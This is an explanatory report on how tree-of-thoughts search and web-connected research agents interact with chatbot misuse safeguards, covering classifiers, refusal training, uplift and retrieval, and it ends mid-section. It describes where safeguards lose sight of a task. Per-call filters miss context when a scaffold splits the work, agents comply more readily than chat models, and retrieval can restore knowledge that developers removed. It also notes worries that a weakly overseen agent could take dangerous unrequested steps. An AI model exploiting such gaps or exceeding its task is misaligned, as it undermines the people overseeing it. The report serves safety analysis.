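# Tree-of-thoughts and web-connected language-model agents: what they change for chatbot safeguards

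## Chat replies, agents and the safeguards around them

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces likely next words, which it learned to do from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT let people talk to such a model through a chat window. The companies that run these chatbots add safeguards meant to stop people from using the model to cause serious harm. They designed most of these safeguards for a simple situation in which a person asks something and the model answers or declines.

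Two newer ways of using the same models fit that situation less well. In tree of thoughts, a planning method, a program has the model propose several next steps, rate them and search among them. In a web-connected agent, a program lets the model run searches, open pages and carry on for many steps towards a goal. Specialists disagree about how much either one adds to what someone trying to misuse a model could do, partly because they measure different things under the same name.

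### How a model produces a chat reply

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes for policymakers how developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the developer runs a huge amount of text through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and changes them slightly whenever the network makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but has not learned to act as an assistant, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Post-training then shifts the weights towards outputs that human raters prefer. The model learns to answer helpfully and to decline harmful requests largely in this second stage.

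When someone sends a message, the product joins it to the developer's standing instructions and any earlier turns, and passes the whole text to the model. The model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), the program picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the reply ends. The model doesn't look anything up. What it writes about a city's grant programme comes from weights fixed when training ended, so if the deadline moved last month, the reply will probably give the old one or make one up. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before the answer, which Bengio and colleagues credit with large gains in mathematics and science, but they still give one answer to each message.

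In the strict sense, a chat reply is one answer by a language model to one message, with no tools and no further steps. Everyday usage is looser. ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access, so knowing that someone used ChatGPT isn't enough to tell whether their message got a chat reply or set off a dozen searches.

### What a scaffold adds

A scaffold is the program around a model. It determines which text goes to the model, in what order, and what happens to the output.

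A volunteer who wants money from a city fund for a community garden can get a decent-looking draft from a chat reply, with gaps where the local facts should be. A scaffold can instead call the model many times. The first call might ask only for a list of what an application needs. On the second, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that a program carries out, in this case a web search for the fund's current rules. The program runs the search and pastes the results into the text for the next call. Fetching documents for the model to work from is called retrieval. Later calls draft a budget, compare it with the rules and rewrite it. The model's weights do not change between calls, so the scaffold also has to supply a memory. It saves the deadline, word limit and spending cap as notes and adds them back to the text when a later step needs them.

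An agent is a model, run in a scaffold, that chooses and carries out several steps towards a goal, usually with tools. Its trajectory is the full record of its run, including every plan, tool call, result and final output. A deep research agent plans a search, reads many web pages and writes a report.

The model inside the agent can be the same one that wrote the chat reply. The scaffold adds current information, room to check and revise, and a way to split up a job too big for one answer. It also adds new ways to fail. If the notes record the wrong spending cap at step three, every later step uses the wrong figure unless some call goes back to the source. Bengio and colleagues warn that when several agents share a job, errors can spread from one to the next. Such agents also exist as products outside laboratories. In the system card for its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI (2026) describes dots,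 a line of always-on agents that run on that model.

### Four safeguards and what each one inspects

Developers use several safeguards together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) lists these measures against the abuse of its models in cyberattacks: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and offline detection followed by threat disruption. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, identifies a similar set in developers' safety frameworks. A further measure, removing dangerous knowledge, takes effect before the model receives any prompts.

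| Safeguard | What it inspects | When it acts | What lies outside its view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The request, as it appears in the text the model is processing | While the model writes | Purposes and later steps that the text does not mention |
| Classifier | A message, an output, or the two together | Before or during the reply | Anything beyond the text it scores |
| Account monitoring | One customer's use over time | Often after the event | What the customer does away from the service |
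| Knowledge removal | Training data, or what the model has learned | Before release | Documents that a tool fetches later |

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests by rewarding it for doing so during post-training, including when testers have written the requests to trick it. The same computation produces refusals and answers, so whether the model refuses depends on how clearly the text it is given reveals a harmful purpose. In a chat, that text is mostly the user's own request, but many steps into an agent's run, it may be a sub-question from the agent's own plan with a web page attached.

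A classifier is a separate model that scores text as allowed or disallowed and can block it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds built by researchers at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. An input classifier scores the incoming message, an output classifier scores the reply alone, and an exchange classifier scores the reply together with the message that prompted it. The researchers' newest system flagged 0.05% of real customer traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous system. Nearly all of that traffic was presumably innocent, so a low figure means few interruptions for ordinary users. It doesn't measure how many harmful requests the classifier catches.

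Requests on a single topic can be harmful or legitimate, which makes them hard for any classifier to sort. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a classifier with freely downloadable weights, addresses this by listing for each topic the behaviour to block and the legitimate uses to allow, such as journalism, victim support and defensive analysis.

Account monitoring looks at a customer's pattern of use and can lead the company to close the account. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, relays OpenAI's finding about its ChatGPT agent that successful weaponisation would probably take repeated requests over weeks or months, giving the company time to notice and step in. It is unclear how well this will hold as agents do more per instruction. One instruction can now start work that used to take dozens of messages, so the pattern that reveals misuse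 shows up in the agent's trajectory, the series of steps it takes, rather than in the customer's chat log. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) also reports OpenAI's view that human reviewers must quickly find the harmful uses that automated detection misses.

Classifiers and account monitoring run on the company's servers, so they don't come with an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. Removing dangerous knowledge changes the model itself, so this safeguard is part of the download. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data, or they can try to suppress what a finished model has learned, which researchers call unlearning. Bengio and colleagues judge filtering promising, more so for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, though developers make errors when filtering so much data. They are less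 optimistic about unlearning, which often doesn't last and can damage abilities that developers meant to keep.

### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is how much better a person or system does at a task with the AI than with some alternative, and the term is meaningless unless the writer states that alternative.

Go back to the garden. Suppose that the fund's assessors mark applications out of 100, and that volunteers like ours score 30 on average with no help at all, 50 with a search engine, 60 with a chat reply and 75 with an agent. (The numbers are invented.) Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to express uplift as a ratio,

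$$U = \frac{\text{performance of the person with AI}}{\text{performance of the person without it}}$$

so that 1 means no gain. The agent's uplift is then 75/30 = 2.5 against no help and 75/50 = 1.5 against a search engine. If we put the chat reply in the denominator as the alternative, it is 75/60 = 1.25. All three figures describe the same agent and the same application.

Which comparison matters depends on the decision. A city wondering whether AI helps applicants at all should compare with the search engine, because nobody now applies without any help. A company wondering whether to add web access to a chatbot that everyone already has should compare with the chat reply. Vaccaro and colleagues, who are concerned with misuse, use conventional tools as the baseline, including open documents, search engines and ordinary software. Multiplying the chat reply's gain over search (60/50 = 1.2)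 by the agent's gain over the chat reply (1.25) gives the agent's gain over search (1.5). Several modest gains can therefore produce a large total gain, which a developer who always compares a new product with the previous one may never notice. Bengio and colleagues make a similar point about open-weight models, where small increases in risk can add up.

If the person could not do the task at all without AI, the ratio's denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a wholly new capability that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. They also hold that the ratio stays comparable across different kinds of measure, including subjective quality scores. That seems too generous, because ratios need a scale with a real zero, such as the number of tasks completed. On a scale of 1 to 5, a rise from 2 to 4 gives U = 2. If the same scale were numbered 0 to 4,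 the same rise would be from 1 to 3 and U would be 3.

Organisations disagree about whose performance "uplift" measures. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a paper on experiments that give AI to some participants and withhold it from others, the research organisation RAND uses the term for any increase in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Security Institute reserves it for studies of how bad actors might carry out harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, with no human in the comparison. Readers who see "significant uplift" in a company document therefore have to check what was compared.

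The debate over biological misuse has usually compared chatbots with search engines. Early sceptics argued that a chatbot could provide nothing that a determined searcher would not find. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes a reply from Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates such risks. He sees a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between receiving a synthesised answer and hunting for the pieces, probably without success. Both sides can be right, because the sceptics are talking about what information exists and Götting is talking about what a given person manages to assemble.

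### Compliance, quality and achievement

People often conflate three questions, although a yes to one does not answer the next: whether the system will comply with a harmful request, whether its output is more detailed and more correct than the alternative, and whether a person achieves more with it.

The refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a system declines, is a simple measure of compliance. According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate for bioweapons requests when it released its Muse Spark model in April 2026. This figure doesn't show what the other 2% of replies contained, which could be vague generalities or something much worse. It also applies only to the set-up that was tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that agents often comply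 with harmful requests more readily than the same models as chatbots. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites tests by Yin and colleagues on 750 embodied tasks, the kind a robot would do, in which the design of the agent affected safety more than the choice of model.

To study quality separately, testers can use a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training, so that they don't mistake a refusal for inability. They then need to work hard to draw out its best performance, a process called elicitation. In one test of answer quality that Bengio and colleagues report, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. But this benchmark tested only knowledge, and nobody had to carry out the answers it scored.

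Achievement depends on the person as well as the model. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which a model's accuracy on its own did not reliably predict how well people did when they worked with it. The agent's draft for the garden may deserve its 75 marks and still fail because the volunteer never got the landowner's signature. She may also trust a confident but wrong paragraph about eligibility and end up worse off than if she had used a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues complain that red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful output from a model, stops as soon as the output appears and so doesn't test what people achieve with it.

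### What the public record showed by October 2026

As of October 2026, there was no public evidence that an AI agent had run a biological-weapons project by itself. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that no agent is publicly known to have independently carried out any step of such a project, from starting it and procuring materials to unsupervised laboratory work and release. Transformer likewise reported in early 2026 that it knew of no real biological attack that AI had enabled.

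This absence is only partly reassuring, because such attacks were very rare before chatbots existed. The United States alone trains nearly 10,000 people a year to doctoral level in the biological and biomedical sciences, Transformer notes, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history remains the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Few people with the skill seem to want to carry out such an attack. While that remains true, the record of attacks will look much the same whether AI gives novices a great deal of help or none.

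Researchers therefore directly study the help that models give. Homeland Security News Wire reports concerns that agents could lower the practical barriers between wanting to do harm and being able to, and that an agent with a broad research goal, outside tools and weak oversight could take a dangerous step nobody asked for. Developers have to decide on safeguards before release, with whatever evidence they have. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon.

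## How a tree-of-thoughts search works

A language model cannot go back and change a token it has already written in a reply. This often does no harm, but when solving a problem depends on the first step, a mistake in the first few words can ruin the reply. Tree of thoughts runs the model inside a search program, so a bad first step ruins only one branch of the search instead of the whole attempt.

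### From a chain to a tree

Tree-of-thoughts search builds on chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. For a problem $x$, the model writes steps $z_1, z_2, \ldots, z_n$ and then an answer $y$, each depending on everything before it. The steps help with arithmetic and logic, but the model still writes them in one pass, so a mistake in $z_1$ stays in the text that produces $z_2$. Self-consistency refines this by sampling many chains and taking the most frequent answer. The vote is only useful when separate chains can reach the same answer, as in a multiple-choice test, and it doesn't correct mistakes within a chain.

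Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, borrowed an older idea from Newell, Shaw and Simon, who began in the 1950s to describe problem solving as a search through a tree of partial solutions. Each point in the tree is a state,

$$s = [x, z_1, \ldots, z_i]$$

which is the problem plus the steps, or thoughts, taken so far. The developer of such a search has to settle how big a thought is, where new thoughts come from, how to judge them, and in what order to explore.

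A thought should be small enough for the model to produce several different good ones, and big enough for the model to judge whether it helps. It might be one equation in a number puzzle, one word in a crossword, or a short plan for an essay.

The generator takes a state and returns $k$ candidates for the next thought. It can sample by running the same prompt $k$ times and relying on chance to make the results differ, which suits long thoughts such as paragraphs. It can also propose by asking for a list of candidates in one call, which suits short thoughts because separate runs would often return the same one. However, according to *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026), models trained to be helpful assistants tend to fill these lists with variations on a few likely ideas.

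The evaluator estimates how promising each state is, and it is usually the same model that generates the thoughts. It can rate each state separately, with a score from 1 to 10 or a label such as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". When a single state is hard to score, as with the coherence of a passage, the model can compare several states and vote for the best.

The search algorithm decides which states to develop. Breadth-first search works one level at a time. It extends every state it has kept, rates the results and keeps the best $b$. Depth-first search follows the most promising state downwards until it reaches a full solution or the rating drops below a threshold. If the rating drops below the threshold, the program abandons everything below that state, which is called pruning, and backtracks to the state above to try the next candidate.

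### The Game of 24, step by step

In the Game of 24, a player makes 24 from four numbers by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing, using each number once. Yao and colleagues illustrate their method with 4, 9, 10 and 13. Each thought is one equation that replaces two numbers with their result, so three thoughts finish the game.

The program starts by asking the model for possible first equations. Suppose that it gets these eight:

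| First equation | Numbers left | Can they still make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 9 − 4 = 5 | 5, 10, 13 | No |
| 4 × 9 = 36 | 10, 13, 36 | No |
| 13 − 4 = 9 | 9, 9, 10 | No |
| 10 + 13 = 23 | 4, 9, 23 | No |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes |
| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes |

The program doesn't have the last column, so it asks the model to rate each set of remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", three times per set to reduce the effect of chance. The model can try a few calculations, or notice that the numbers are too big or too small. The program then keeps the five sets with the best ratings. Only three of the eight sets can succeed, so even with perfect ratings two dead ends go through to the next level.

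For the second step, the program asks for new equations from each of the five states. The equation that works from 4, 4 and 10 is 10 − 4 = 6, from 6, 9 and 13 it is 13 − 9 = 4, and from 3, 4 and 9 it is 9 − 3 = 6. All three leave 4 and 6, so a program that recognised these as the same state could develop it once instead of three times. Duplicates are easy to detect when the states are numbers, but Sharon lists detecting them reliably in ordinary prose as an open problem.

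The third step is 4 × 6 = 24, and the program can combine the equations into (13 − 9) × (10 − 4) = 24.

To see how much work this involves, assume eight proposals per state throughout, a breadth of five and three ratings per candidate. The first level takes one call to propose and 8 × 3 = 24 calls to rate. The second takes five calls to propose and 5 × 8 × 3 = 120 to rate, and so does the third:

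$$25 + 125 + 125 = 275$$

In this illustration, the search makes about 275 calls instead of one. The actual number varies because the number of proposals differs between states and a program can stop once it has an answer.

In their appendix, Yao and colleagues report that the tree search generated about 5,500 tokens and cost $0.74 per game. A hundred separate chains of thought generated 6,700 tokens and cost $0.47, so the tree was about 80 times as long as one chain. The tree's reported cost doesn't quite match its token count. At 3 cents per 1,000 tokens read and 6 cents per 1,000 written, prices that reproduce the appendix's other rows, its tokens would have cost about $0.37, half the stated amount. Either way, the search cost less than a dollar per game in 2023. In a writing task, the tree cost about five times as much as a chain, and the researchers give a general range of 5 to 100 times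 as many generated tokens.

### What the first experiments found

Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4, then the leading model, on 100 fairly hard games in May 2023.

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| Direct answer | 7.3% |
| Chain of thought | 4.0% |
| Majority vote over 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Best of 100 direct answers | 33% |
| Best of 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree, breadth 1 | 45% |
| Tree, breadth 5 | 74% |

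"Best of 100" counts a game as solved if any of the hundred attempts is right, so it assumes there is a way to pick out the right one. Even with that advantage and more generated text, the chains solved fewer games than the tree. These results are too old to show how current models would do on the same game, but they explain why the method attracted so much attention.

Some of that attention was probably excessive. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that 150 direct attempts per game, checked by a program that always recognises a correct answer, solved 70% of the same test games, nearly as many as the tree search. At the prices Yao and colleagues paid, 150 direct attempts would have cost about $0.20. The 70% is also double what Yao and colleagues got from 100 direct attempts, so the prompts or the model version probably differed. The game is also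 easy to search. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) reports that a search using a measure from classical planning research could discard 88.2% of the game's states on average. Doing well at this game shows that a method can search a small space whose answers are trivial to check.

Gains on the other tasks Yao and colleagues tried were more modest, or larger but from a very low base. In the writing task, the model had to produce four paragraphs ending in four given sentences. In blind comparisons of 100 pairs of passages, some of the researchers preferred the tree-of-thoughts passage in 41 and the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and found the rest about equal. GPT-4's own coherence scores averaged 7.56 out of 10 for the tree and 6.93 for the chain. But revising one direct draft up to five times scored 7.67, so a much simpler scaffold did just as well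 on this task.

On small crosswords, the share of correct words rose from 15.6% with a chain to 60% with a tree, although the tree completed only 4 of 20 puzzles. On school mathematics, where GPT-4 already did well with a chain, the score rose from 86% to 90%. On a set of general-knowledge questions, it rose only from 82% to 83%, because the model lacked facts that it couldn't get by searching through its own ideas but might find through a web search.

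### How chains and trees fail

About 60% of GPT-4's chains in the Game of 24 had already failed after the first equation. In the table above, for example, a chain that opens with "4 + 9" is left with 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. The model continues anyway and produces something that looks like an answer. In a tree search, the same opening is one of eight candidates, and the program can drop it.

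The search has to drop the right candidates, and that depends on the evaluator. In the crosswords, GPT-4 sometimes rated a correct word as impossible because it didn't recognise it. For example, it treated "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda". Pruning on such a rating discards a correct solution. When Yao and colleagues turned pruning off, the program found the correct solution to three puzzles that it could not solve within 100 steps with pruning. It still did worse overall because it wasted so many steps on hopeless branches. Turning off backtracking hurt more, cutting the share of correct words from 60% to 20%.

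How good the evaluator has to be depends on the task. In the Game of 24, the search still solved 64% of games when the weaker GPT-3.5 rated GPT-4's proposals, but only 31% when GPT-4 rated GPT-3.5's. Poor proposals did more damage than poor ratings in this game, presumably because checking a pair of small numbers is easy. *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* (2024) found that tree search worked well with an evaluator that was always correct, but most of the openly available models it tested were mediocre at judging candidate plans. When a long plan can't be checked quickly, a tree search with a poor evaluator may use hundreds of model calls and still choose the wrong branch.

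Classical search theory makes this weakness precise. Sharon describes tree of thoughts in the terms that researchers have long used for route-finding and puzzle-solving programs, which rank each state $n$ by

$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where $g$ is the cost of getting to the state and $h$ is an estimate of the cost still to come. If $h$ never overestimates, an algorithm such as A* is certain to find the cheapest solution. In tree of thoughts, $h$ is usually the model's opinion of how likely a state is to succeed. A developer can turn that likelihood into a cost by taking its negative logarithm, but this changes only the units. The estimate may still be wrong in either direction, so the guarantee is gone. In none of the twelve implementations that Sharon tabulates does a program calculate $h$ from an explicit model of the problem.

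Breadth-first search with a fixed breadth adds another risk, since it never returns to a state it has dropped. Keeping five states per level limits the tree's size, but if the only good state ranks sixth, the search cannot recover it. More computing doesn't necessarily help either. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila and Maurya, 2026) tested two tree-search methods with small Llama models on mathematics problems, using budgets of 3,000 to 10,000 tokens. One method merged similar branches so aggressively that it ran out of branches to explore before it had used its budget.

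### Search moves inside the model

Researchers soon tried to get the benefits of search without hundreds of calls to the model. *Algorithm of Thoughts* (2023) put worked examples of a search, including dead ends, into a single prompt so that the model would write its own search in one reply. This used fewer tokens than tree of thoughts, but produced a new kind of mistake in which the model found the solution and then kept searching.

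The next step was to train models to search without a program directing them. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes how developers can do this by using an external search to generate training data. Another method is reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that turn out well. *LLM Post-Training* (Kumar, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) describes each reasoning step as an action that can be given credit or blame for the final result during training. Such training produced reasoning models that try an approach, detect a problem, and go back to try another within one long answer.

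The comparison in the 2023 table therefore no longer holds for a reasoning model. The model's single chain can contain much of what the tree's program used to supply, so an external search may only repeat work the model already does. The external program can still hold more branches than fit comfortably in one answer, and it can call a calculator or another reliable check at every step. Experiments are needed to show how much these advantages help.

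### How much an external scaffold still adds

Tree of thoughts belongs to a larger family of techniques that improve a finished model without repeating its expensive initial training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such techniques by their compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training computation an unimproved model would have needed to do as well:

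$$\text{gain} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used to train the model, and $C'$ is the amount needed to match the improved version without the technique. Most of the techniques had gains above 5 and some above 20, while any extra training they needed typically took under 1% of the original computation. An agent scaffold had a gain above 10 on a programming test but took about 80 times as much computation to run. The researchers estimated that tree of thoughts takes about 100 times the normal computation to run, but they had too little data to estimate its gain. They took all their figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single one. The gains are also specific to particular tests, whereas extra training tends to help more generally.

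Newer comparisons disagree about whether the choice of scaffold matters much. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. One of METR's usual scaffolds, ReAct, is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Another, Triframe, resembles one level of a tree search. Several copies of the model propose actions, others rate them, and the program carries out only the best. Unlike a tree search, Triframe doesn't keep the rejected actions to return to.

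METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared ReAct and Triframe with two commercial coding scaffolds that their makers had tuned for their own models. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of statistical resamplings of the results. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Preliminary runs also suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct's plain loop and GPT-5 with Triframe, so Triframe's method of rating several options before each action may help one model and not another. METR ran these tasks with no human involved, while people normally use the commercial products interactively, and it thought its adaptations of those products could be improved.

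Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger effects. The study tested five models with three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The scaffolds were ReAct, one that wrote a plan and then carried it out, and one that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and 14 points higher when those runs counted as failures. The gap for GPT-5.5 was 4 to 6 points. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but on the harder tasks Opus gained more from the structured scaffolds than the smaller Claude models did.

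The 28 points probably overstate what planning adds to a current model in normal use. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the scaffold may have supplied planning that the model would otherwise have done itself. ReAct, the weakest scaffold for Opus on those tasks, also had different tools from the other two. METR's comparison included no weak scaffold, so it shows that good scaffolds perform about equally well, not that scaffolds add nothing. Neither study tested a full tree with backtracking, and it remains unclear how much one would add to a current reasoning model. It may well add little where the model can already check its own work and a lot where only an outside program can.

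### What a safeguard sees of a tree search

A tree search turns one user instruction into many calls to the language model. Each call covers a small part of the task, and only the program running the search contains the full record of the task.

How much context a single call contains depends on how the developer built the scaffold. In Sharon's account, every call includes the whole sequence of thoughts, starting with the original problem, so the model and any classifier can see what the step is for. In the program Yao and colleagues built for the Game of 24, each call passes on only the numbers that remain. A call about 4 and 6 does not include the four numbers the game began with. This is harmless in a puzzle, but the missing context matters for filters that score one call at a time. A monitor with access to the full trajectory has that context. Yao and colleagues point out that the steps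 of the search are in readable language, so a person or a classifier can follow how the program got from the request to the result.

A reasoning model searches within one long answer that follows directly from the user's request, so subgoals need not become separate calls. In that respect, this kind of search is closer to the situation chatbot safeguards were built for than the 2023 tree-of-thoughts search was.

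Yao and colleagues warned that later applications connected to outside systems or people could make harmful uses easier. But as of October 2026, no public study appears to isolate the effect of tree search on misuse uplift by giving the same model the same tools and token budget with the search switched on and off. The closest work concerns safety scores. Starace cites a 2026 study by Gringras, with 62,808 test runs on six models, which found that scaffolds changed measured safety only slightly when the test format stayed the same. That result doesn't show whether a person would get further with tree search than with a chat reply.

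Developers have to judge a model's risk before they know which scaffolds others will build for it. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting at a lower level of ability than the one considered dangerous, to allow for improvements that come after release.

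## How an agent with web access researches a question

An agent with web access can look up facts missing from the model, which tree search alone cannot do. It can also retrieve a wrong or outdated fact and rely on it for the rest of its work.

### The reason-act-observe loop

Many web agents use ReAct, the plain loop that METR and Starace tested. Its name is short for reasoning and acting, and the tree-of-thoughts paper's lead author had published it a year earlier. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, had a language model alternate between writing a thought, requesting an action and reading the result. The program keeps a running record of the task, called the context:

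$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

Each $a$ is an action and each $o$ is an observation, the text that came back. The model picks its next action based on this record. ReAct's innovation was to count free text as an action too. A thought such as "this page gives the date but not the founder, so I need another search" goes into the context and influences what the model does next, but it changes nothing outside the program and brings back no observation.

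The question-answering experiments used three deliberately crude tools. The first returned the opening five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or five similar titles if the page didn't exist. The second found the next sentence containing a given phrase, like the find function in a browser. The third ended the run with an answer. The researchers showed Google's PaLM model a few worked examples, then tested it on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia pages, and on Fever, where the task is to judge whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim.

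| Method | HotpotQA | Fever |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, no search | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Actions without thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Majority vote over 21 chains, no search | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| ReAct, then the vote if ReAct finds no answer | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| The vote, then ReAct if the chains disagree | 34.2% | 64.6% |

On HotpotQA, ReAct alone did slightly worse than chain-of-thought prompting without search. The best results came from combining search with the model's own knowledge.

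To see why, the researchers read 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs of each method. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors, which included getting stuck repeating the same thought and action, caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain-of-thought. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful, after which the model had trouble recovering.

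*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the claim that ReAct works because it alternates thoughts with actions. In planning tasks such as a text-based household game, ReAct's performance came mainly from worked examples that closely resembled the task, and trivial changes to those examples could disrupt it. This criticism matters less when an agent looks up facts, since a correct date on a page is useful whatever thought came before the search. Newer agents also rely less on worked examples, because developers use reinforcement learning to train models to search over several steps. FutureSearch (2025), a company that published a benchmark of web research, stopped asking for a written thought when it ran reasoning models in its own ReAct loop, but kept the cycle of acting and observing.

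### From a query to an answer

Web retrieval has four stages: forming a query, fetching documents, adding them to the context and writing the answer. The simplest systems go through these stages once, which researchers call retrieval-augmented generation. An agent can repeat them, using what it has read to choose the next query. In *Needle in the Web*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) examined the intermediate steps of several search systems and found problems throughout this process.

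The model first turns the question into search terms, ideally words that the wanted page is likely to contain. Some agents typed in abstract instructions instead. Others ran a broad search and then tried to narrow the results with a second search, but this searched the whole web again.

Next, the program sends the query to a search engine, which returns titles, addresses and short extracts. The program then opens some of the pages. All three open-source agents in the study frequently got an empty response or an error message when they tried to open pages, even from sites as popular as CNN. FutureSearch found in May 2025 that Claude's web products apparently couldn't read PDFs, the format in which many public bodies publish their rules.

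The program then adds the text to the context. Because pages can be long, some scaffolds pass on only the passages that match the search, which has sometimes kept an agent from recognising the right page in its results. The model can use whatever the program adds, including knowledge that a developer has removed from the model.

Finally, the model writes an answer from the context. Wang and colleagues found that agents often relied on an extract from the search results without checking the page it came from.

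### Planner, searcher and writer

A deep research agent makes many of these retrievals as part of a larger project. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of such systems, divides their work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and generating a report. Developers can assign these jobs to a planner, one or more searchers and a writer. These roles may all use the same model, each with its own instructions and context.

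In Anthropic's Research feature for Claude, a lead agent plans the work and hands parts of it to subagents that search in parallel. Each search subagent has its own context window (the limited amount of text a model can take in at once), explores one aspect of the question, and sends the lead agent a condensed version of its findings. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's reason for this design: "The essence of search is compression." The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* reports that the system also includes a subagent for citations.

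The design suits questions that split into independent parts, such as looking up the same facts for three countries. According to Anthropic, it is a poor fit when all the agents need the same context or their tasks depend heavily on one another. Compression can also remove details the writer needs. If a searcher passes on a figure without its date, the writer cannot tell that the figure is old unless it goes back to the page.

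### A heating-grant question, step by step

Suppose a housing charity wants to know which of three countries gives a middle-income household the most money towards replacing a gas boiler with a heat pump in October 2026. The countries and details are imaginary. The work costs 12,000 in each country, in a common currency, and the household earns 45,000 a year.

| Stage | What the agent does | What it finds | Could a chat reply have supplied this? |
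|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Lists what it needs for each country: the national scheme, the amount, any income limit and whether the scheme is open | Nothing yet | Yes |
| Arvland | Searches for the national grant and opens the energy ministry's page | 40% of the cost, up to 5,000 | Only if the model had learned the terms and they hadn't changed |
| Belmark, dead end | Searches for the national grant and rewords the query twice | Installers' adverts and a national scheme that closed in spring 2026 | No, if the closure came after training |
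| Revised plan | Reads a news item about regional funds and switches to Belmark's capital region | The name of the region's heating fund | Perhaps, as a suggestion to look for regional funds |
| Belmark, second attempt | Opens the fund's rules | A flat 4,500 for households earning under 50,000 | Very unlikely |
| Coria, conflict | Opens an installer's site and the government's page | 6,000 on the installer's site, 4,000 on the government's | No, not the current figure |
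| Coria, check | Looks at the dates and searches for a third source | The installer's page dates from 2025, and a newspaper reports that the government cut the grant in July 2026 | No |
| Report | Calculates each grant, ranks the countries and cites the pages | Arvland 4,800, Belmark's capital region 4,500, Coria 4,000 | The layout and arithmetic, but not the current figures or checked citations |

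The result depends on which of the conflicting figures for Coria the agent uses. The installer's figure of 6,000 would move Coria from last to first, and the report would look just as convincing.

The agent's original plan assumed that every country had a national scheme, and its failed searches in Belmark showed that this was wrong. A chatbot replying without web access could easily make the same assumption, with no search results to contradict it. The agent then had to choose between giving up, using the closed scheme and changing the plan. Its report should explain that the Belmark figure covers only one region, so the searcher needs to pass that on to the writer.

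### What web access adds

The clearest gain from web access is facts newer than the model's training data, such as the cut in Coria. How much this helps depends on the subject, since grant rules may change every year and school chemistry hardly changes.

A model probably won't reliably reproduce rare facts that appeared only once or twice in its training data, such as the rules of a regional heating fund, even though they may have been online for years. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) measured how much retrieval improved the answers of Llama 3.2, a small model with 3 billion weights. Another model scored the answers from 1 to 5 by comparing them with reference documents.

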